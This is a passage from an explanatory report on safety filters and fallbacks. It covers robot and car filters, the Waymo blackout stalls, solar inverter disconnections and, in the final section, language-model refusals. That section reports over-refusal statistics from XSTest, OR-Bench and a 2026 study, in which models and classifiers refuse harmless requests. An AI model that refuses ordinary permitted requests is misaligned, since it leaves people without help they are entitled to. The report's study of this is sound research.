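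The result also depended heavily on a few calibration scans. When Yun and Azizan kept scans whose uncertainty scores were within five standard deviations of the mean, instead of one, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96% to 28%.

The ensemble had 180 fewer collisions and 479 more stalls per 1,000 runs than no allowance, so it is better if a collision is more than 2.7 times as bad as a stall. But SCOD prevented the same collisions and also reduced stalls. In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot met an obstacle in what looked like dense fog. It collided in 97% of runs without an allowance and in none with either version. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test could not show whether the allowance would have kept it from doing anything useful.

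### Learning from prediction errors

Confidence and uncertainty scores are indirect evidence about whether a model is wrong. A filter can also predict what will happen next, compare the prediction with the outcome, and widen its safety margin when the error is large.

Adaptive conformal inference is a standard rule for doing this. The filter keeps a list of its past errors and adds a margin large enough to cover a share 1 − a of them. After each step it updates a:

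a(next) = a(now) + λ(α − err),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. A lower a gives a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each exceedance lowers a by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is an exceedance.

The rule guarantees that, over T steps, the share of exceedances differs from α by at most (max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + λ)/(λT), where a₁ is the starting value of a. If a₁ is 0.2, this is 17/T, so the share can be as high as 37% after 100 steps and about 22% after 1,000. Unlike the guarantee for the fixed conformal thresholds described earlier, this one doesn't require exchangeability, so it still holds when conditions change. But because it limits only an average, a filter could meet it while making most of its errors at the corners, where they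 matter most.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai apply the rule to a learned safety filter and call the result ACoFi. The filter estimates the safety of a proposed action, then compares that estimate with a second one made after the next camera image arrives. An overly optimistic first estimate counts as an error. The filter switches to the fallback when the estimate minus the current margin is too low.

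The researchers tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering varied randomly, although its model had learned from steady motion. In runs of about 600 steps, the car averaged 2.4 steps below the safety limit with ACoFi and 3.4 with a fixed threshold, and ACoFi used the fallback more often (26 steps compared with 18). In a harder navigation task with α = 0.2, unsafe steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with the fixed threshold to 36 with ACoFi. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one. The counts of unsafe steps are based on the filter's own learned estimate of safety, not on collisions, so a filter that misjudges danger could also score well.

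Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft and treat early violations as the feedback that makes the filter more conservative. A long period without errors makes it less conservative. With the same settings and a starting value of 0.2, if none of the first 80 predictions is too optimistic, a rises to 1 and the extra margin is zero. If conditions then change and every prediction is too optimistic, the margin rises above zero only after 20 errors in a row, because the list still consists mostly of zeros. At ten checks a second, that takes two seconds. Real models usually make some small errors all the time, so the delay would normally be shorter.

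ACoFi failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test. To avoid this failure, they use the same update rule with a different error, the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next image.

The filter then evaluates a proposed action by its worst plausible result. It draws a ball around the predicted next state, with a radius set by recent prediction errors, and searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the fallback takes over. When the predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter hardly differs from an ordinary one. When the simulated car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle, which the car hit when it used the other filters.

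In the robot-arm task, the arm knocked over the vase less often with this filter than with ACoFi when the researchers altered the model's time step or delayed its camera images. The arm also left more tasks unfinished than with ACoFi, partly because its ordinary policy had not learned to resume after an interruption. Because of the search, each check on the real robot took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 for ACoFi, but this was still fast enough for the robot's 15 checks a second.

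A large error does not always mean danger. In the tomato-throwing test, the error jumped when the tomato bounced as the arm picked up the dustpan, although nothing had gone wrong. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large ball would contain states that could never occur. The filter adds no further protection for errors beyond the cap. With the settings for the simulated arm, their guarantee holds with 95% probability and allows the error to exceed the radius in about 32% of the steps in a 1,000-step run. It also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs.

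### Errors that appear too late

These filters can measure an error only after they have let an action through, but they have to choose their margin beforehand. That choice also affects the error, because it changes the action. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) describe this difficulty as circular in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*.

On the wet road, the delay would make the method fail. While the car travels at a steady speed, the filter's predictions are as accurate as on a dry road. The first error appears only when the filter commands harder braking than the wet surface can provide. At γ = 0.55, the car then has about 19 metres left and needs 32 to stop. At γ = 0.08, it has slightly less than 19 metres left and needs 19.4. In both cases, even an instant adjustment would come too late for the car to stop in the remaining distance.

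A filter can avoid this by starting with a wide margin and narrowing it as evidence accumulates. Cao and Bansal start with the largest permitted radius for this reason. Trakas and colleagues base their method on this idea and use a statistical test to decide when a narrower margin is acceptable.

In the simplest example, the test score starts at 1. The filter multiplies it by 1.05 after each step in which the error would have stayed within the narrower margin, and by 0.55 after each step in which it would not. If the narrower margin had at least a 10% chance of failing at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that, at some point during the test, the margin's chance of failing was below 10%. Without failures, the score reaches 20 after 62 steps, and each failure cancels about 12 successful steps.

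The evidence concerns the past, and the risk may have grown since. Trakas and colleagues therefore also require a known limit on how fast the risk can increase, and they return to a wider margin once the risk could have grown too high within that limit. They also assume that designers have a margin that covers every possible error and always leaves the machine some permitted action. Designers may have neither the limit nor such a margin for a condition that nobody foresaw.

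*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that holds a bank of candidate models with different values of, for example, friction, wind or payload. At each step, the filter ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few movements, then requires an action to be safe under every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the best model's. With zero tolerance, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, and raising the tolerance adds more models until it guards against the whole bank.

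They tested it on a simulated drone that had to pass through five gates with an unknown load while the wind repeatedly reversed. The drone reached its goal safely from all 26 starting points. Three other adaptive filters had success rates of 62% to 88%, and a filter with fixed worst-case bounds avoided every collision but never reached the goal. The other adaptive filters could not represent the load's effect on the controls, so the comparison partly measures differences in what the models could represent. A wider tolerance increased the drone's typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

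The guarantee holds only if the bank contains a model at least as pessimistic as the truth and the tolerance is wide enough to retain it. AL-Sunni and colleagues offer no way to confirm either condition while the machine is running. In their tests on a physical miniature racing car, they set the tolerance to zero. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres, whereas it crashed when the same controller used a fixed model. But the tyres were slipping throughout, so the car's movements constantly provided evidence about its grip.

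The car approaching an obstacle at a steady speed provides no such evidence. Suppose the filter's bank contains two models, with friction coefficients of 1.05 for a dry road and 0.6 for a wet one. Both predict steady driving equally well, so a filter with some tolerance retains both and has to keep the car safe under the more pessimistic one. With γ at 0.55, it would start braking about 38 metres from the obstacle on either road, and would stop in time on the wet one. Because it would never brake harder than a wet road allows, it would never detect that the road was dry unless the designers added the short brake test described earlier.

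## When the fallback is itself a hazard

A filter's guarantee depends on its fallback, and designs such as UNISafe assume that using the fallback has no downside. The usual fallbacks are stopping, disconnecting or asking a person. All three have caused problems in deployed systems, sometimes because the fallback was wrong for the situation and sometimes because hundreds of machines used it at once.

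### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle's fallback should bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 document defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped on the hard shoulder meets this definition, but so can a car stopped in a live traffic lane.

The definition compares stopping with driving on. It sets no upper limit on the risk that remains after the car stops, and it mentions only crashes. If a stopped car holds up an ambulance, a patient may die without any crash.

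The United Nations has adopted a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of the draft rules on automated driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to those rules by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a person to take over when asked must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself if that person does not respond. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it was, and stopping a car usually achieves no more than that.

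On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), though national governments still had time to object. UN News reported that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them after release. To show this properly, a manufacturer would have to justify its fallback for the places where its cars are likely to use it.

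### Pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise explained the cause when it recalled 950 cars the following month. After a collision, its software could either keep the car where it was or pull it out of traffic. The software pulled the car over because it wrongly classified this collision as a side impact.

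Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car left in a lane can cause a second crash. In this case, pulling over caused injury, and staying put would have been much safer. The software had classified the impact as one of the collision types it could represent, much as the monitor with a two-item list could report only "clear" or "obstacle".

Designers trust fallbacks partly because they are simpler than the systems they replace. Choosing between two fallbacks is less simple, because the software has to judge the situation using sensors and models that may have just failed.

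To remedy the problem, Cruise made its cars stay still after more kinds of collision. Two years later, another company's cars caused a different problem in the same city by staying still.

### Waiting at a dark junction

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explained that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and it stands still until the worker answers.

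The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is Waymo (2026), the company's answer to the commission's questions. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

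| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to bring some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
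| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The last two rows show that suspending the service did not clear the streets. The cars still had to park or return to a depot, and some couldn't. The backlog doesn't explain every obstruction, because firefighters had to move a car more than two hours before the surge in requests (second row).

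### What the figures count

City officials and reporters have repeated two figures from that day, both from Waymo's own data: nearly 1,600 stops, and more than 60 cars that people had to move by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how the company would not give the number of stops at a public conference on 9 January, claiming it was confidential. Waymo disclosed the number voluntarily three weeks later.

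Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. San Francisco calculated that someone had to retrieve the car after as many as 64 of the stops. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says the figure given at a public hearing on 2 March 2026 was at least 63. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported it as "more than 60". SFCTA's summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

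Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams and waits behind other vehicles, and that some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way. Even if dark signals had caused every stop, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But a two-minute wait and a two-hour wait each count as one stop, and at the hearing the company declined to say how long the obstructions lasted.

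SFMTA found 42 separate reports in the city's records of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car. Seven described stationary Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case holding up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency thinks it missed many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency, but accepts that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

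Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second source of human help, was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

### Was waiting an overreaction?

On an ordinary day, a car that asks for confirmation blocks a lane for perhaps only half a minute, and a person may notice something the car has misread. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages.

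Suppose that blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm per minute and a collision does 1,000. A half-minute wait for a check is then worthwhile if the check lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.0005. For a 20-minute wait, the reduction must be more than 0.02, which is 40 times as much. The car's view of the junction may be the same in both cases, but the number of other cars waiting for an answer is different. A car that decides from its own camera images cannot take that number into account.

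In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts suspected that a loss of mobile-phone service had cut the cars off from their remote workers. In a later filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests instead. If that is right, the cars could still connect to the remote workers, but there were too few workers to handle the requests promptly.

### How a help desk fills up

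To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that 800 cars share ten remote operators and that each request takes an operator 30 seconds. (These numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it has for its fleet.) Together the operators can answer 20 requests a minute.

If each car asks once an hour on average, the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of less than two seconds for a free operator, even though some requests arrive in clusters. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every 20 minutes, the fleet at first sends 40 requests a minute, twice what the operators can answer. Ten minutes later, about 157 cars are standing still, and a new request takes nearly eight minutes to reach an operator.

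The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no further requests. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the operators can answer. If N is the number of cars, m the number of answers per minute and T the average driving time between a car's requests, then mT cars are moving and N − mT are waiting. Dividing the waiting cars by m gives the waiting time:

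wait = N/m − T,

or practically nothing if T is larger than N/m. In this example, N/m is 40 minutes.

| Average driving time between requests | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Almost none | A few seconds at most |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 30 minutes |

If the driving time is halved from 60 minutes to 30, the fleet goes from almost no waiting to having a quarter of its cars standing still. A test in normal traffic would give little warning of this, because the operators would be busy only two-thirds of the time and nearly every car would get an immediate answer.

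Hiring more operators helps, but the company would need 20 to keep up with one request per car every 20 minutes, and about 13 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. The ratio N/m is also why city officials asked Waymo for its ratio of operators to cars. To grow safely in this respect, a fleet has to add operators as it adds cars.

The example is optimistic in assuming that waiting cars don't affect the others. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. A writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that people may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car independently. Blocked cars may also send their own help requests, which would shorten T and lengthen the queue.

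### Deciding once for the whole area

Waymo has made two changes that address the queue directly. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there no longer need to ask about each dark signal. In the example, cutting requests by two-thirds would return the help desk to its normal load without extra operators. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

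Another option would be a time limit, after which a car that has had no answer treats the junction as a four-way stop. That would keep waits short, but on the evenings when unusual junctions are most common, cars would cross without a check.

The regional setting has a similar weakness. It replaces many separate decisions with one, so if staff mark the wrong area, or a junction inside it needs special care, every car there receives the same misleading information. During the December outage, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car relying on the regional setting has to recognise those officers by itself.

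Waymo apologised at the hearing, but in its January filing it had argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans, joint exercises with public agencies and duties that increase with fleet size. The city also disputed that the problem was new, because in June 2025 its dispatchers had spent five calls and 38 minutes on the same hotline without getting an effective response. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported renewed calls for stricter regulation while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were also trying to expand.

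In April 2026, California's motor-vehicle department adopted rules that let local officials restrict driverless cars' access to certain areas during emergencies, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Keeping cars out of an area prevents them from blocking it, but it does not move cars already stuck there.

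### Cars that did too little

Waymo's recalls point to too little caution, although the blackout could suggest that its cars were too cautious and needed a less sensitive setting. The company filed two recalls on the same day in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes one for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

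The filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another case, in which a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, where police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan was also confused the first time he met such a roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

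California's motor-vehicle department called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo has since withdrawn its cars from freeways across the country until it has a better remedy, in effect narrowing their operational design domain. This fallback works well because Waymo can apply it before a trip begins, so no car has to pull over in traffic.

The recall about directed traffic followed a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

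In the earlier example of the police officer at a junction, the car's filter had no variable for gestures. The Waymo car did better because it responded to the gesture, but it stopped treating the order as in force once the officer was out of sight, when it should have kept waiting.

Earlier filings with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describe other ways of doing too little. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road may detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars may enter freeway construction zones at speed because they fail to recognise the zone or give too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

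A similar conflict may lie behind Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses. Its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights went out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo designed its system to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A feature that keeps cars from blocking a bus could make them too likely to pass one. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the software update worked, because most of the reported violations came after it.

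These filings don't show that the changes made after the blackout caused the later failures, but they do show that no single caution setting could have fixed both kinds of failure. A more cautious setting might have helped at the flooded lane but would have produced even more requests at the dark signals, and a less cautious one would have done the reverse.

### Solar plants that disconnected together

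Electricity grids are a second example, in which machines respond in thousandths of a second without human help. A solar plant feeds the grid through inverters, devices that turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. The inverters have to follow the grid's voltage and its frequency, which in North America is 60 hertz (cycles per second). If either goes far outside its normal range, an inverter can protect itself by disconnecting.

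On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath major power lines in southern California and caused a series of short circuits. Protective equipment cleared one at 11:45 a.m. in less than a twentieth of a second, but output from solar plants still fell by almost 1,200 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that the plants' inverters had stopped in response to the short circuit, even though it had not cut off any of the plants.

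About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, and these inverters calculated the frequency from such a short stretch of it that they got a value below 57 hertz and disconnected at once. The actual frequency stayed above 59.8 hertz throughout. The inverters could represent a low frequency but not a distorted wave, so they treated the distortion as a low frequency.

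The grid lost about another 450 megawatts when inverters correctly measured the low voltage and stopped feeding current until the voltage recovered. Engineers call this momentary cessation. A grid that has just had a short circuit needs that current to recover, so the response is less mild than it looks.

Disconnecting would have been a poor response even if the frequency had really been low. Frequency falls when generators supply less power than customers use. A plant that disconnects widens the shortfall, so the frequency falls further and may reach the level at which other plants disconnect too.

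The first remedy was to make inverters measure for longer before they act on frequency. It worked, but only for misread frequency. In October 2017, short circuits from another Californian fire, Canyon 2, caused the grid to lose about 900 megawatts of solar power. NERC found no more disconnections from that error, but many inverters stopped because of low voltage, and others disconnected because of very brief high voltage.

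The general remedy is a ride-through requirement, under which a generator must stay connected and keep operating during a disturbance of specified size and length. NERC's standard, PRC-029-1, covers large inverter-based plants, and federal regulators approved it in July 2025. It sets a minimum time that a plant must stay connected in each of several voltage and frequency ranges. Outside those ranges, the plant may disconnect to protect itself.

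The 2003 version of the engineering standard IEEE 1547 required small generators on local lines to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency was abnormal. One reason was that a generator left running can keep a line live after the utility has switched it off, which endangers repair crews. When small generators were few, their sudden disconnection hardly affected the grid. Once they supplied a large share of the power, the effect was significant, and the 2018 version required them to stay connected through many disturbances. It still requires them to disconnect from a line that has become isolated from the grid, because the danger to repair crews remains.

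### Harmless alone, harmful together

A response that does little harm when one unit uses it can do great harm when many units meet the same unknown condition and all use it, as happened with the stalled taxis and the disconnected solar plants.

A simple model of a grid shows why a single unit cannot detect this hazard. Suppose 30 solar plants supply 40 megawatts each, and the grid operator holds 1,000 megawatts in reserve. If up to 25 plants disconnect, the reserve covers the loss and no customer notices. If all 30 disconnect, the grid is 200 megawatts short and customers lose power. An engineer who considers one plant at a time, with the others running, will find that disconnecting does almost no harm. The cost inequality is correct, but its C depends on whether the other 29 plants also disconnect.

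Error rates for single units also fail to reveal the problem. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of stopping needlessly in any given minute. If the cars err independently, about eight stop in an average minute, and more than 20 stop in fewer than one minute out of 10,000. If they all react to the same cause, none stop in 99 minutes out of 100, and all 800 stop in the other one. Both fleets average eight stops a minute, and every car has the same false-intervention rate, so calibrating or certifying cars one by one cannot distinguish the two fleets.

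Conformal calibration also has this limitation, both for false interventions and for the missed hazards discussed earlier. To limit simultaneous stops across a fleet, designers would need records of whole fleets meeting the same event. Such records are scarce because each citywide blackout supplies only one.

Fleets of identical machines are especially exposed. Eight hundred cars with the same software tend to become unsure about the same things, whereas human drivers at a dark junction hesitate for different lengths of time, and a few go when they shouldn't. Deliberately varying the machines' settings can spread out their responses. For example, solar plants could disconnect at slightly different thresholds, so that the first disconnections might give the grid time to recover before other plants followed. But if the original threshold was set for a sound safety reason, some units will then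 operate on the wrong side of it.

Correlation also makes an unknown condition easier to recognise across the fleet. One car that requests help with a dark signal may have a dirty lens, but if 50 cars request help at 30 neighbouring junctions within five minutes, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. Waymo's new alert relies on this pattern. The first few cars don't trigger it, and once it is triggered, staff have to decide what the rest should do before the queue grows long. With the invented figures used above, 157 cars would be waiting within ten minutes, so the company needs to make that decision in advance.

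## Refusals and fallbacks in language models

A language model's safeguards work much like a car's filter. They either let a request through or intervene, usually on incomplete evidence. A needless intervention leaves the user with no answer or a worse one. If the safeguards miss a hazard, the model could help someone write malicious software or, at the extreme, build a biological weapon.

### The parts of the controller

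Developers build some refusal into the model itself by training it on examples of declining harmful requests, so one network both generates the answer and determines whether to give it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varies the wording of such examples to reduce needless refusals. The changes barely affected the models' scores on general tests such as arithmetic and physical reasoning.

Classifiers are closer to the monitor of a safety filter. They are separate, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains its biology classifier on examples that follow written rules about what to allow, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flags an input or output, the fallback may be a plain refusal or a reply from a less capable model. A model can also answer only part of a request.

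The share of interventions that come from classifiers, rather than from the model itself, varies a lot between companies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models with 7,664 prompts from public test collections. Classifiers stopped 794 of the prompts meant for Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. A test of Opus 5 without its classifiers would therefore have missed about half of these interventions. OpenAI's classifiers stopped 146 prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's stopped 38 and 19 for its two models.

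AI developers rarely learn what a user did with an answer, whereas car companies usually find out when one of their cars hits something. Refusal rates therefore depend on somebody's judgement of whether a request was harmful, rather than on recorded outcomes.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A false refusal is a false intervention by a language model's safeguards. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, which treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs.

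XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, which are small edits of the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

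Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. In some partial refusals, it warned against killing before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, cut full refusals to 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the safe ones, mostly questions about fictional characters. A model from Mistral refused almost no safe prompts but complied with more unsafe ones than the other models did. A protective system prompt made it safer but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

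Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate harder ones. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five that were meant to sound harmful but be safe. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts as a check.

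In a test of 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more safe ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order.

The labels are a weak point because the three voting models passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. If 10% of the candidate prompts were harmful, the upper limit Cui and colleagues assume, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. That is about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. Mislabelled prompts could make up a larger share of the hard subset, because the researchers chose prompts that models had refused, and models refuse harmful prompts more often. Some refusals counted as false in that subset may therefore be correct.

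### Rates in 2026

Jordan's figures come from August 2026. Two language models from other companies graded each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both classified it as one. XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject contain prompts that their makers consider harmless, while HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Prompts refused | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
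| Claude Opus 5, model only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, since 0.4% is a single prompt, but the newer collections still do. The classifiers almost quadrupled Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset. Opus 5 refused about 91% of the harmful prompts that reached it. Many never did, so the first row does not mean that Opus 5 would answer 40% of harmful prompts without the classifiers.

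The trade-off that Cui and colleagues found seems to persist, though five models are not much evidence. These models rank in almost the same order on OR-Bench as on HarmBench when Opus 5's blocks are included. The comparison excludes a sixth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Jordan does not break down its blocks by collection.

Developers report much lower rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless test prompts, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals mostly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model's rate as among the lowest of recent models. In tests of security-related programming, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably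 than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

These figures are not comparable with Jordan's. OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that earlier models refused. Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen everyday prompts produce very few refusals. Anthropic also ran the refusal tests in the Opus 5 system card without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, and those safeguards can make a large difference. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of another Anthropic system card, reports very low rates of false refusal for a model that the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

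The measured refusal rate also depends on the grading method. When Jordan searched GPT-5 mini's replies for standard refusal phrases, the refusal rate across all the collections was 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the two graders, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the graders' 11.5%. Cui and colleagues used a phrase search for their 80,000 prompts, though their spot checks on two models found only small discrepancies.

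Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. If a session has 20 requests and each is equally likely to trigger a classifier, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. But some requests are more likely to trigger one than others, so the 5% could include nearly every session held by biologists and security researchers and almost none held by anyone else.

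### Unfamiliar requests or familiar-looking harm

The robot filter UNISafe intervened because a situation was unlike its training data. False refusals seem to have a different cause, since the prompts that produce them resemble known harms.

Results from XSTest suggest that strangeness is not the main trigger for Llama 2's refusals. Some of the test's prompts are bizarre. They apply either a real form of discrimination to a nonsensical group, as in "Why should white grapes not have kids?", or a nonsensical form of discrimination to a real group. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 60% of the first kind and 16% of the second. It fully refused 96% of the prompts that put violent words in a safe setting, such as a question about a popular video game. These ordinary questions should have caused the fewest refusals if strangeness were the main trigger. The comparison is rough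 because there were 25 prompts of each kind and all of them resembled harmful requests in some way.

Jordan's study also tested more directly what models respond to. It used 265 requests for something usable, such as a procedure or a script, that a model had refused on some attempts and answered on others. Each request was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan sent each rewritten request four times, and 263 of the 265 were never refused. About 29 would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

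Whether these models refused depended on whether the answer would give the user something to act on, not just on whether the request mentioned a sensitive topic. That criterion is closer to the actual danger than the word-matching of 2023. But the rewriting changed both the wording and the thing requested, and it did not vary how familiar the request was.

One result hints that models may refuse more often when the input is unfamiliar. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to several models in each of nine languages. OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused none in English or German, but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu, languages that probably make up far less of its training text. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *HealMed* warns that differences in refusal rates may reflect company policies as well as the models' behaviour.

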